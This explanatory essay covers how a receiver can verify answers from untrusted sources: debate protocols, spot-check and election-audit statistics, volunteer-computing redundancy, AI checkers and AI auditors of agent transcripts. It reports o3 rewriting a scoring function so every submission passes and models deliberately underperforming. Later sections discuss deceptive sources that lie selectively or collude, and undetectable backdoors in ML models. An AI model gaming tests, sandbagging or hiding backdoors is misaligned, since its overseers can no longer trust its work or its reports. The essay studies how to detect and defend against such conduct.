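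But the estimator can cast the same doubt on a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true, an estimate of 99% for each is slightly too low, but a human judge may not be precise enough to notice. The protocol is therefore guaranteed to work only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument that a program works can be stable if the program passes many overlapping tests, because no single test is decisive, while an argument that depends on a long series of steps that must all be true is usually unstable. An honest prover who has only unstable arguments will lose, so in these cases the protocol rejects true claims, though it still protects against accepting false ones.

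The theorem's original definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in the main result. The July 2026 version replaces that definition. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when both sides argue honestly and follow the rules of the debate, models can disclose information through the transcript that they should not.

### Experiments with judges

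The best-known experiments with debate used reading comprehension. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, people who had read a passage argued about a difficult question in front of judges who had not read it. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate. When they instead questioned a single expert, who might be defending the wrong answer, they were right 74% of the time.

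Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had to answer without reading the passage or a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In a broader study that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did better with debate than with a single adviser that was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The judges also did clearly better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the results of that second comparison were mixed.

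In the reading tests, the debaters could quote the passage, so the judge had some solid evidence. The tests mainly show that debate can give a judge facts it lacks. They are weak evidence about long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find, the kind prover-estimator debate addresses. The models in these experiments are also several generations old, and a stronger debater might be better at exposing a false argument or at defending one.

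## How many answers have to be checked?

Debates and refereed disputes require work on every answer that is questioned. If a receiver has 100,000 answers and an expert with time to check 300, the receiver has to accept most of the answers unchecked.

If a share q of the answers is bad, each answer picked at random is good with probability 1 − q. The chance that m random checks miss every bad answer is therefore

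(1 − q)ᵐ.

If 1% of the answers are bad, checking 299 answers finds at least one bad one with a probability of just over 95%. This probability is almost the same whether the 299 come from 100,000 answers or from 100 million. But if one answer in a million is bad, checking a thousand finds a bad one only about one time in a thousand.

By the same formula, if n checks find nothing wrong, the receiver can be 95% confident that the share of bad answers is below about 3/n, because a larger share would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, so there could still be up to 1,000 bad answers among 100,000. If one of the 300 is bad, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

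Spot checks can measure and limit frequent errors, but they give little protection against a rare, disastrous one. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad answer among 100,000, the receiver would have to check 95,000. If it can tell which answers could do the most damage, it should check all of those and sample the rest. Financial auditors do something similar when they make a $10,000 invoice ten times as likely to be inspected as a $1,000 one.

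The formula assumes that the source can't predict which answers the receiver will check, and that the checker recognises every bad answer they read. But experts and AI checkers both miss errors. If the expert notices only 80% of the bad answers they read, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373.

### A worked election audit

Spot checks work better when the receiver only wants a total. In an election, a few miscounted ballots can't change a clear result, so auditors who distrust the counting machines only need to rule out errors frequent enough to change the winner. Random checks are good at finding frequent errors.

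*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives an example with 10,000 paper ballots. The machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, a margin of 5% of the ballots. If the runner-up actually did at least as well as the reported winner, the machines got the difference wrong by at least 500 votes. One wrong record can change the difference by at most two votes, by giving one candidate's vote to the other, so at least 250 ballots, or 2.5%, must have wrong records.

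The auditors draw ballots at random, read each one and compare it with the machine's record of that ballot. If 2.5% of the records are wrong, the chance that 96 draws miss them all is 0.975⁹⁶, or 8.8%. Lindeman and Stark's rule lets the auditors stop after 96 matching ballots, which keeps the chance of confirming a wrong winner below the maximum they allow, called the risk limit, of 10%.

For a 10% risk limit, the general rule requires 4.8/m matching ballots, where m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast. Errors in the winner's favour lengthen the audit. At a 5% margin, the auditors need 28 more ballots if a machine counted an invalid ballot for the winner, and 140 more if it counted a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner. If doubt about the result remains, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result.

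*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out that an audit cannot limit the risk of a wrong result standing if it can never lead to a full count. It proposes a simple alternative, counting each race in full with a preset probability, whatever the sample shows. If that probability is 5%, a wrong result has at least a 5% chance of being corrected, but correct results are counted in full just as often.

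Checking a fixed percentage of ballots also means checking too many in some races and too few in others. A 1% sample of ten million ballots is 100,000, although 24 matching ballots would be enough at a margin of 20%. In a race with 10,000 ballots and a margin of 0.5%, a 1% sample is only 100 ballots, but the rule requires 960.

When machines keep no record of individual ballots, auditors can treat the sample like an opinion poll and see whether the reported winner leads in it. In Lindeman and Stark's version, they keep a score that starts at 1. If the winner reportedly got 60% of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The auditors stop when the score passes 9.9 and move to a full count if it falls below 0.011. In a race that was really tied, the two multipliers average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's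 money in a fair game and has only about a one in ten chance of growing from 1 to 9.9.

The table compares the two methods at a 10% risk limit, assuming that every ballot has a valid vote and the machines made no errors.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots to compare with machine records | Ballots to poll, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 24 | 120 |
| 55% | 10% | 48 | 480 |
| 52% | 4% | 120 | 3,860 |

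Halving the margin doubles the sample needed for a comparison but roughly quadruples it for a poll. A poll's sample must be large enough to distinguish the winner's lead from sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

Auditing an election by whole batches requires checking far more ballots than auditing by single ballots. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) estimates that Connecticut, at a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, would need to check around 1,200 ballots if they were compared individually and more than 500,000 if they were compared in batches. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculates that a finer-grained method would have needed about 1,300. Ballots in the same batch tend to share errors, so a second ballot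 from that batch adds less information than one from another batch. For the same reason, a receiver with 100 AI-written reports usually learns more about the error rate by checking one random paragraph from each than by checking one whole report.

### What the auditors still have to trust

In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, which includes a Senate race with a margin of 12 percentage points. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to select the ballots. The dice prevent anyone from choosing convenient ballots, and at a 12-point margin about 40 matching ballots would satisfy Lindeman and Stark's comparison rule. Critics objected that the audit looks at only a fraction of the votes, and one said that a dice roll is not an audit. They also wanted an investigation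 of who had voted, a separate question that even a full hand count of the ballots would not answer.

The paper ballots have to be complete and unaltered. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots.

Auditors also need a trustworthy list of how many ballots each box holds, or some ballots will have the wrong chance of selection. Fuller and colleagues point out that errors in this list can invalidate the audit if they are about as large as the margin. Counting every box by hand avoids the problem, but in their model it takes 95–99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks, which gives figures accurate to about 10%. Auditors use these figures to rule out gross errors in the machines' counts, then hand-count a random selection of boxes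 to test for smaller errors. In their model, this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster for California at a 3% margin.

A cheating machine could also exploit an audit in which the auditors pull out a ballot, read the number printed on it and look up the record with that number. The machine can print one number on several identical ballots, so that they all match the same correct record. It can then fill the leftover records with invented votes, and the auditors will never look these up because no ballot carries their numbers. Fuller and colleagues therefore add a test for repeated numbers. Auditors who start from a random record and look for its ballot don't need this test, because an invented record has no ballot to match.

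### Software independence

Election audits can tolerate faulty or malicious machines because the paper records do not depend on them. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. In the strong form, officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election.

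A paperless touchscreen machine does not meet this definition, because the only record of the vote is the one its software wrote. Adding a printout that voters can check makes the system software-independent. If the law also accepts the printouts as official ballots, the system is strongly software-independent. Rivest and Wack reject a second electronic record from a different vendor as a substitute, since both records would still depend on software. They also doubt that testing the machines is enough. One machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes had room for only 3,000 and lost 4,400 votes. A test would probably have missed this unless someone had cast thousands of trial votes.

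Software independence still requires people to look at the evidence. Voters may not read their printouts, and a blind voter may need software to read the printout aloud.

The idea also applies to AI agents. If an agent keeps a company's accounts and also writes the only log of what it did, the company has no independent record to check, like a voter using a paperless voting machine. Bank statements that the agent cannot alter would provide that record, as paper ballots do in an election.

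### Work done by strangers' computers

Many jobs leave no paper record, and the receiver can check a result only by computing it again. Volunteer computing projects have this problem on a large scale. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software most of them use to distribute scientific work. About 700,000 devices were taking part in volunteer computing, and the projects trusted none of them.

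By default, BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their answers match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third computer and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, required three matching results in its first year and later two, from computers with different owners, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013).

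BOINC can send all copies of a job to computers of the same type so that rounding differences don't cause false mismatches, but those computers may share a flaw.

Agreement also means little when almost every job has the same answer. In a search for prime numbers, a cheat could return "not prime" every time and usually match the honest computers. Anderson's remedy is to require extra output that depends on the intermediate steps. Spot checks have the same weakness. An AI model that screens contracts for a rare clause could pass nearly every check by always reporting that the clause is absent, without reading the contracts.

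Running every job twice wastes at least half the computing capacity. BOINC can reduce this by counting how many results in a row each computer has got right. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. The total work falls from twice the minimum to nearly the minimum. Anderson says this can keep the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. But the error rate is an average, and a volunteer who wants to spoil one particular result can first build up a good record, which makes a check on that result unlikely.

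### Planting tasks with known answers

A receiver can also mix in tasks whose answers it already knows. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* analyses random checks on workers, some of which are saboteurs. When a worker fails a check, the receiver bans that worker and discards everything it has submitted.

Suppose checks make up a share q of the work, and each worker does n tasks. A saboteur that cheats on a share s of them survives with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ. Cheating on everything leads to an early ban, and cheating very rarely does little harm. The saboteur does the most damage when s is about 1/(qn). If a fraction f of the workers are saboteurs, this limits the average share of wrong results to roughly

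1/(qne) × f/(1 − f),

where e is about 2.718. If a fifth of the workers are saboteurs, each worker does 50 tasks and a tenth of the work is checks, the worst strategy is to cheat on one task in five. The limit is then 1.8%, compared with 20% if nobody checks, and the checks add only about 11% to the work. Requiring two matching answers for every task would at least double it.

Sarmenta combines checks with voting to reach much lower error rates. The receiver estimates the probability that each result is correct from the number of workers who agree on it and the number of checks they have passed. It sends out more copies of a task until that probability is high enough. When a fifth of the workers cheat, the combined method needs about three times the original work to reach one error in a million, while simple voting would need more than 32 times. However, the simulated saboteurs cheat at a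 constant rate from the start, so the result does not cover a saboteur that behaves well until the receiver trusts it.

Planted tasks work only if workers cannot tell them from real ones. A worker who recognises the planted tasks can answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. If the receiver reuses a planted task too often, workers can identify it by comparing the tasks they were given.

Bans are also less effective if a banned worker can return under a new name. The limit on errors then becomes roughly f/(ql), where l is the number of tasks a saboteur does before leaving and rejoining. In the same example, saboteurs that leave after ten tasks raise the limit to 20%, the same as with no checks.

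### Making cheating unprofitable

A ban works by removing the cheat. Penalties can also prevent cheating in the first place, if the source weighs what it might lose. Suppose a source gains g from a wrong answer that gets through and loses L if the receiver catches it. If the receiver checks each answer with probability c, and a check always finds the cheating, honesty pays when

cL > (1 − c)g.

With g = 1 and L = 99, c only has to exceed 1%. Checking slightly more than one answer in a hundred would almost always miss a single lie, but a source that understands the odds still has no reason to lie.

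Deterrence is weakest when a single lie is worth a lot to the source. If g is 10,000 and L is still 99, the receiver has to check more than 99% of the answers. It can't always raise L instead, because a source cannot lose more than it has. Rivest and Wack add that detection deters only if the receiver can identify who was responsible and hold them accountable.

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) uses payments to keep two self-interested providers honest. In its Minimal Refereed Mechanism, both providers run the same program. If their reports match, the receiver pays each of them the cost of the work plus a small profit. If not, the receiver settles the dispute much as in refereed delegation, then pays a far larger sum to whoever defends their report successfully and nothing to the loser.

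For example, suppose the work costs 10 and settling a dispute costs almost nothing. The receiver pays 11 for matching reports and 22 for winning a dispute. If the providers agree to submit the same made-up answer, each makes a profit of 11 without doing any work. But a provider that breaks the agreement and runs the program makes a profit of 12, so the agreement collapses. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, the only equilibrium is for both providers to report the right answer, so the receiver compares two reports and never has to settle a dispute.

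This method requires both providers to care only about the payments and the cost of the work, which wouldn't be true of a provider that stood to gain 1,000 elsewhere from a wrong answer. It also requires that they can't make a binding deal to share the winnings, which rules out two providers with the same owner. Unlike ordinary refereed delegation, it doesn't require either provider to be honest by nature.

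Paying outsiders to look for errors is less reliable. Kong and colleagues discuss TrueBit, a 2017 proposal in which anyone could challenge an answer, and a provider whose answer was wrong lost a deposit. In equilibrium, providers still cheat occasionally. If they never did, challengers would find no errors and stop checking, which would make cheating profitable again.

### Does an AI model have anything to lose?

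Penalties can deter a company that sells access to an AI model from secretly substituting a cheaper one, because the company can lose money, contracts and its reputation. It is much less clear that penalties can deter the model itself, which has no savings to lose. Its operators can retrain or withdraw it, but this counts as a loss in the inequality only if the model has goals that retraining or withdrawal would frustrate, and takes them into account when it answers. Nobody knows how to estimate L for a model.

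Penalties during training change the model, so they can make wrong answers rarer whether or not the model anticipates any loss. But they act only on the errors that the checks find, and they may leave the model with a tendency to make errors that the checks miss.

A model that keeps no memory between conversations is also a little like Sarmenta's worker who returns under a new name. But all copies of a model share the same weights, so a receiver that catches one copy lying has good reason to stop using them all. This would be a large loss to a model that cared about the future work of its other copies. Such a model might also expect a very large gain from one well-chosen lie, and the receiver would then have to check almost everything.

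It is safer to rely on removing a model that fails a check, since this works even if the model is indifferent to the consequences. If the receiver checks 1% of the answers at random and removes the model at the first lie it finds, a model that lies every time gets an average of 99 lies through before it is caught. The receiver can then discard those answers too, if it has not already acted on them. A model that lies only once has a 99% chance of not being caught.

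## How well do AI systems check the work of other AI systems?

An AI checker can read all 100,000 answers when a human expert has time for only 300. But it accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

Suppose 20% of a source's answers are right, and the checker passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker passes 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The receiver accepts 270 answers, and only about 70% of them are right.

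More generally, let p be the share of the source's answers that are right, t the chance that a right answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

In the example, this is 1/4 × 9.5, or about 2.4 to 1. Reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false alarms. If the checker passed every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 70% to 71%. If it passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the share would rise to 96%.

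When an answer fails the check, the receiver can ask the source to try again until one passes. Researchers call this resampling. In the example, it takes 3.7 attempts on average. The receiver gets an answer to every question, but each accepted answer still has only a 70% chance of being right, because every attempt is a new draw with the same odds. Retrying works much better with a check like the one for matrix products, where f can be one in a million.

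### More attempts can make the results worse

The 70% figure assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the source answers half the questions correctly every time and the other half wrongly every time. With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the same checker accepts about 47 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right. With up to ten attempts at each question, it accepts answers to practically all of the 50 questions the source gets right, but also to about 33 of the 50 it gets wrong, so only about 61% of the accepted answers are right.

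Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. They had language models write at least 50 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks. They used the tasks' original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

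The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues counted each right program as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong one as a loss of 4. With those values, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing cost nothing. Some models benefited from many more attempts when the loss was smaller, and it was better not to use a weak model at all when the loss was large enough.

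Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, however many attempts they made. These models are now old, but newer models also face a ceiling because the checker accepts some wrong programs. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

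Repeating the check can also raise it. If the checker in the first example has to approve an answer twice, and its mistakes in the two checks are independent, f falls from 10% to 1% and t from 95% to 90%. About 96% of accepted answers are then right. If the checker accepts the same wrong answers every time, the second check catches none of them.

In 2026, Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested repeated checks with older OpenAI models. Six copies of a model voted on each answer, and if too few approved, the source tried again. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the source ended up giving a wrong answer 62% of the time. Voting lowered this to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the other test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password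 secret from a user who tried to trick it. Voting reduced the share of replies that leaked the password from 22% to 3.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its results match its own formula only for a threshold of three.)

Watts and Sokol prove that adding votes can make failures as rare as the receiver wants, if some good answer is approved more often than any bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can confirm this condition for every possible answer. They estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost between 109 and 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. That estimate comes from at most 100 sample answers per test, too few to rule out a rare bad answer that the checkers would approve more often than any good one.

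### Reading what agents did

AI agents leave records of their actions and reasoning that are often too long for people to read. In late July and August 2026, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining an incident involving its agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long. METR, the nonprofit that led the work, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The delegated work used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

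Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote further warnings from the investigators. One of the analyst models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and had also run some of the agents in the experiments under investigation. The investigators added that their method could not be relied on if the analysts were deceptive. In a post reproduced in the newsletter The Code, the investigating team reported that the analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Each analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the material. The team tried to check the most important claims by hand, but had no complete set of right answers from which to calculate the analysts' error rate.

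Measuring that rate requires transcripts that people have already labelled. Hall and Thompson had five models audit agent transcripts in which human reviewers had marked misconduct. When the false alarm rate was 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the agents that had cheated on tests. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten a scoring function so that every submission would pass, and every auditor flagged it. The strongest auditors also caught around 80% of cases of deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides what it can do.

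In most of the cases of underperformance, researchers had told a model to do badly and then removed the instruction from its written reasoning, so the detection rate could be different for a model that underperforms without instructions. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts, and Hall and Thompson left the prompt unchanged to keep their results comparable with an earlier study.

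Most of an auditor's flags can be false alarms even if its detection rate is good. Suppose an auditor reads 100,000 transcripts, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The table shows the result for three rates of misconduct.

| | 100 bad transcripts | 1,000 bad transcripts | 10,000 bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Bad transcripts missed | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
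| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.6% | 14% | 64% |

In the first column, someone has to read about 63 flagged transcripts to find one bad one, and the auditor misses 20 bad ones. A stricter auditor would miss fewer but raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

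An estimate is easier because the receiver can subtract the expected number of false alarms without knowing which flags are false. If F is the share of transcripts flagged, a the false alarm rate and d the share of bad transcripts that the auditor catches, the share that are bad is

(F − a) / (d − a).

In the last column, the auditor flags 12.5% of transcripts. The formula gives (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%, which is correct even though more than a third of the flags are wrong.

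The method is much less accurate when misconduct is rare. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5.1%, but the receiver believes it is 5%. If 10,000 transcripts are bad, the estimate is about 10,100, but if only 100 are bad, the estimate is 233. In the second case almost all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false alarm rate adds more to the estimate than the real cases do. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best where misconduct is not much rarer than false alarms. Comparing two groups of transcripts can also work if the auditor has the same error rates on both.

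### Checking without an answer key

AI reviewers of scientific papers are similarly hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typing mistakes and slightly altered numbers to reversed conclusions. Twelve AI review systems then read the altered copies and the originals.

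The best system on each set found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% of those in the machine learning papers. The choice of model mattered a great deal. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small models trained specifically on paper reviews or error detection found less than 3%.

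Zubeldia and colleagues also used AI judges to score the reviews. One panel of three models was given a description of each planted error and decided whether a review had found it. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Another panel decided, without an answer key, whether general complaints about the original papers were justified. Its verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58.

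The figures for false complaints are less certain than the detection rates, because the judges often disagreed about them. Even when judges agree, they may share errors. For most systems, the panels and other checks found that less than 10% of complaints were clearly false. This is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with a 5% false alarm rate on good transcripts. The scoring of complaints about mathematics also used the same checking software as Skepthical, the review system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, which may have made Skepthical's complaints look more reliable than they were.

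A receiver that wants an AI to check new work usually has no answer key. The second panel's task is therefore closer to what the receiver needs, although the first panel's results look more reassuring.

### A different model

Using a checker from another model family is an obvious precaution against shared errors and favouritism. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing how often each judge credited reviews from its own family with how often the other judges credited the same reviews. On average, judges credited their own family's reviews less often than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points on the astrophysics papers and 0.2 points on the machine learning papers. But these judges had the answer key, which left little room for favouritism, so the result is weak evidence about judges that work without one.

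In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges on a task that required more judgement. In the benchmark they studied, AI agents tackle open research problems and write papers about their results. An AI judge then reads each paper and the agent's files to decide whether the paper honestly reflects the work. The official judge had passed only 21 of 135 papers. On a sample of 30, a judge from a different company passed twice as many as the official one.

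Both judges ranked the companies that made the agents in the same order. A receiver could therefore have some confidence in a comparison between companies, but little in the pass rate. The second judge ran on different software, so the gap between the judges may not be due to the model alone. The gap also doesn't show which judge was right. A second model can show that a verdict is uncertain, but the receiver needs something else to settle it.

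### A different method

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a popular method of checking numbers, in which a program only searches the agent's files for each number, missed most of the important errors. People labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might report an accuracy figure for one model that the agent had obtained with another. The search would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

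They therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around each number with the labels in the files, to check whether the number comes from the right result. It uses fixed rules and no AI model. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%). An AI checker given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

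The program certified only 23% of all claims. Of the claims it did not certify, people could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so treating every uncertified number as false would have rejected many correct ones. The program works best as a first step that certifies what it can and passes the rest to an AI checker or a person. Even correct certification shows only that the experiment produced the number, and the experiment may have been badly designed.

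Different methods also helped the paper reviewers. Skepthical always fetches cited papers and compares them with the claims made about them. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, possibly because the models already knew that literature well enough. Claude Code, a coding agent, could write and run short programs to check calculations. With the same model and detailed instructions, this raised the detection rate in the astrophysics papers from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical errors.

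In the astrophysics papers, the citation and numerical errors that Skepthical found were almost uncorrelated with those that Claude Code found (about 0.04). If their misses were fully independent, the two together would find about 61% of the citation errors and 98% of the numerical ones, compared with the 47% and 91% that the better system found alone. Using both would also mean sorting through the false complaints of both.

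Giving an AI checker a better method doesn't guarantee that the checker will use it. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. When given only a one-sentence instruction, it also wrote no programs and detected fewer errors than the same model did in a single call without tools.

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, found the same reluctance in agents that received false results from their tools. They gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and calculation tools. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool's result with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Sonnet 5.

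When the agents had to reconsider every answer before submitting it, accuracy returned to 100% for both. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The agents asked an independent reviewer for help in 7 of 54 trials and used a separate mathematical check in 19 of 55. They answered correctly in 25 of those 26 trials, although they may have checked mainly when the error was easy to notice.

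The perfect score probably overstates what reconsidering can do. The problems were easy enough to work out without a tool, and each trial had at most one false result. In 11 of the 55 trials where the agent had to reconsider, it repeated the same calculation and got the true value, but a tool that was always wrong would have returned the same error again.

### Planted errors and human samples

Planted errors let a receiver measure how much a checker misses before relying on it. Zubeldia and colleagues' results show why the receiver should also include unaltered work. A short prompt that listed four kinds of error to look for raised GPT-5.5's detection rate on astrophysics from 61% to 69%, but also raised the share of clearly false complaints from 9% to 17%. A much longer prompt left detection at the original 61% and lowered that share to 3%. Someone who counted only the planted errors would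 have chosen the short prompt without noticing the extra false complaints.

The measurement is accurate only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. AI models made the changes in the test papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues note that natural mistakes may be distributed differently. A mistake in the design of an experiment, for instance, is harder to plant than an altered number and probably harder to find. A receiver can make the test more realistic by adding errors found by people in earlier work of the same kind.

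Human review of a random sample can show errors that the AI judges share. In a study by Zubeldia and colleagues, one researcher picked an astrophysics paper at random and judged every review of it without seeing the AI panel's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a review with finding an error when the researcher thought it had not. The panel may therefore be slightly too generous, though one person's check of one paper is not enough to be sure. Nobody checked the panel that worked without an answer key, although its judges disagreed most and human review would have been more informative there.

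When misconduct is rare, human review works better on a sample of the transcripts the AI auditor has flagged than on a random sample of all transcripts. In the example with 100 bad transcripts out of 100,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no bad transcripts. If the 500 are instead drawn at random from the 5,075 flagged transcripts, about eight will be bad. The receiver can then estimate that the flagged pile holds about 80 bad transcripts, give or take 30, without knowing the exact false alarm rate.

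The 20 bad transcripts that the auditor missed are harder to find because they are among almost 95,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including even one of the bad ones. To estimate how many bad transcripts the auditor misses, the receiver needs planted cases or transcripts that people have already labelled.

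## What changes when the source is trying to deceive?

Researchers have mostly tested AI checkers on sources that were not trying to fool them. A hostile source can do things that a faulty one can't, and each of these abilities breaks an assumption that some of the methods rely on.

A deceptive source can choose when to err, so it may answer correctly for months and then lie when it would gain the most. Checking a random sample still works on answers the source has already given, although it easily misses a single lie. But a sample of past answers no longer represents future ones, so neither a good record nor passing a test before release guarantees that a model's later answers will be correct.

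A hostile source can also choose only errors that the check will miss. A measured false acceptance rate is then a poor guide to how many errors will get through. Only a sound check still gives a guarantee, because its limit on false acceptances holds whatever the source submits.

The voting formulas assume that sources make errors independently, which is false when sources coordinate their lies. If every source takes part, refereed delegation no longer has the one honest member it needs, and the risk bound of consensus sampling becomes useless.

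Finally, a hostile source can get harm past a sound check by hiding it in something the checked claim leaves out, in an input that nobody tries, or in the tools the receiver uses to do the checking.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when an application contains a tiny secret alteration. The company could then sell approvals to anyone who wanted a loan.

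The paper proves that such a backdoor can be practically impossible to detect. The first proof covers a bank that can only submit applications and look at the decisions. It applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so a billion test applications would reveal no more than a thousand. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

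An expert who examined the network itself might still notice the part that verifies signatures. The second proof rules out detection even when the bank has all the model's weights and training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that no efficient method can find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network of points.

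In this second construction, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. A cryptographic proof that the training ran correctly would therefore not rule out the backdoor, unless the bank supplied the random numbers or could verify where they came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept. In most neural networks, the random numbers are only a starting point, and long training then changes them. They leave open whether a backdoor with the same guarantee could survive that training. The theorems show that a model's clean test record cannot rule out a backdoor, though they do not show that any model in use has one.

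### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors without first detecting them. The method builds on self-correction, which recovers correct answers from a program that is wrong on only a few inputs.

Suppose a model should compute 2x + 1 for numbers between 0 and 10, but an attacker has made it return 50 at x = 3. To find the value at 3 without querying that point, the receiver picks two random points on the same side of 3, say 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17. The line through these two results gives the correct value, 7, at x = 3. The receiver repeats this with new points and takes the median of the values it finds for x = 3.

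As in self-correction, each of the two points, taken by itself, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so the model will probably be right at both, even if the attacker chose the input the receiver cares about. An older defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers at inputs close to the one in question. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers at all of those nearby inputs, which hardly affects its average accuracy.

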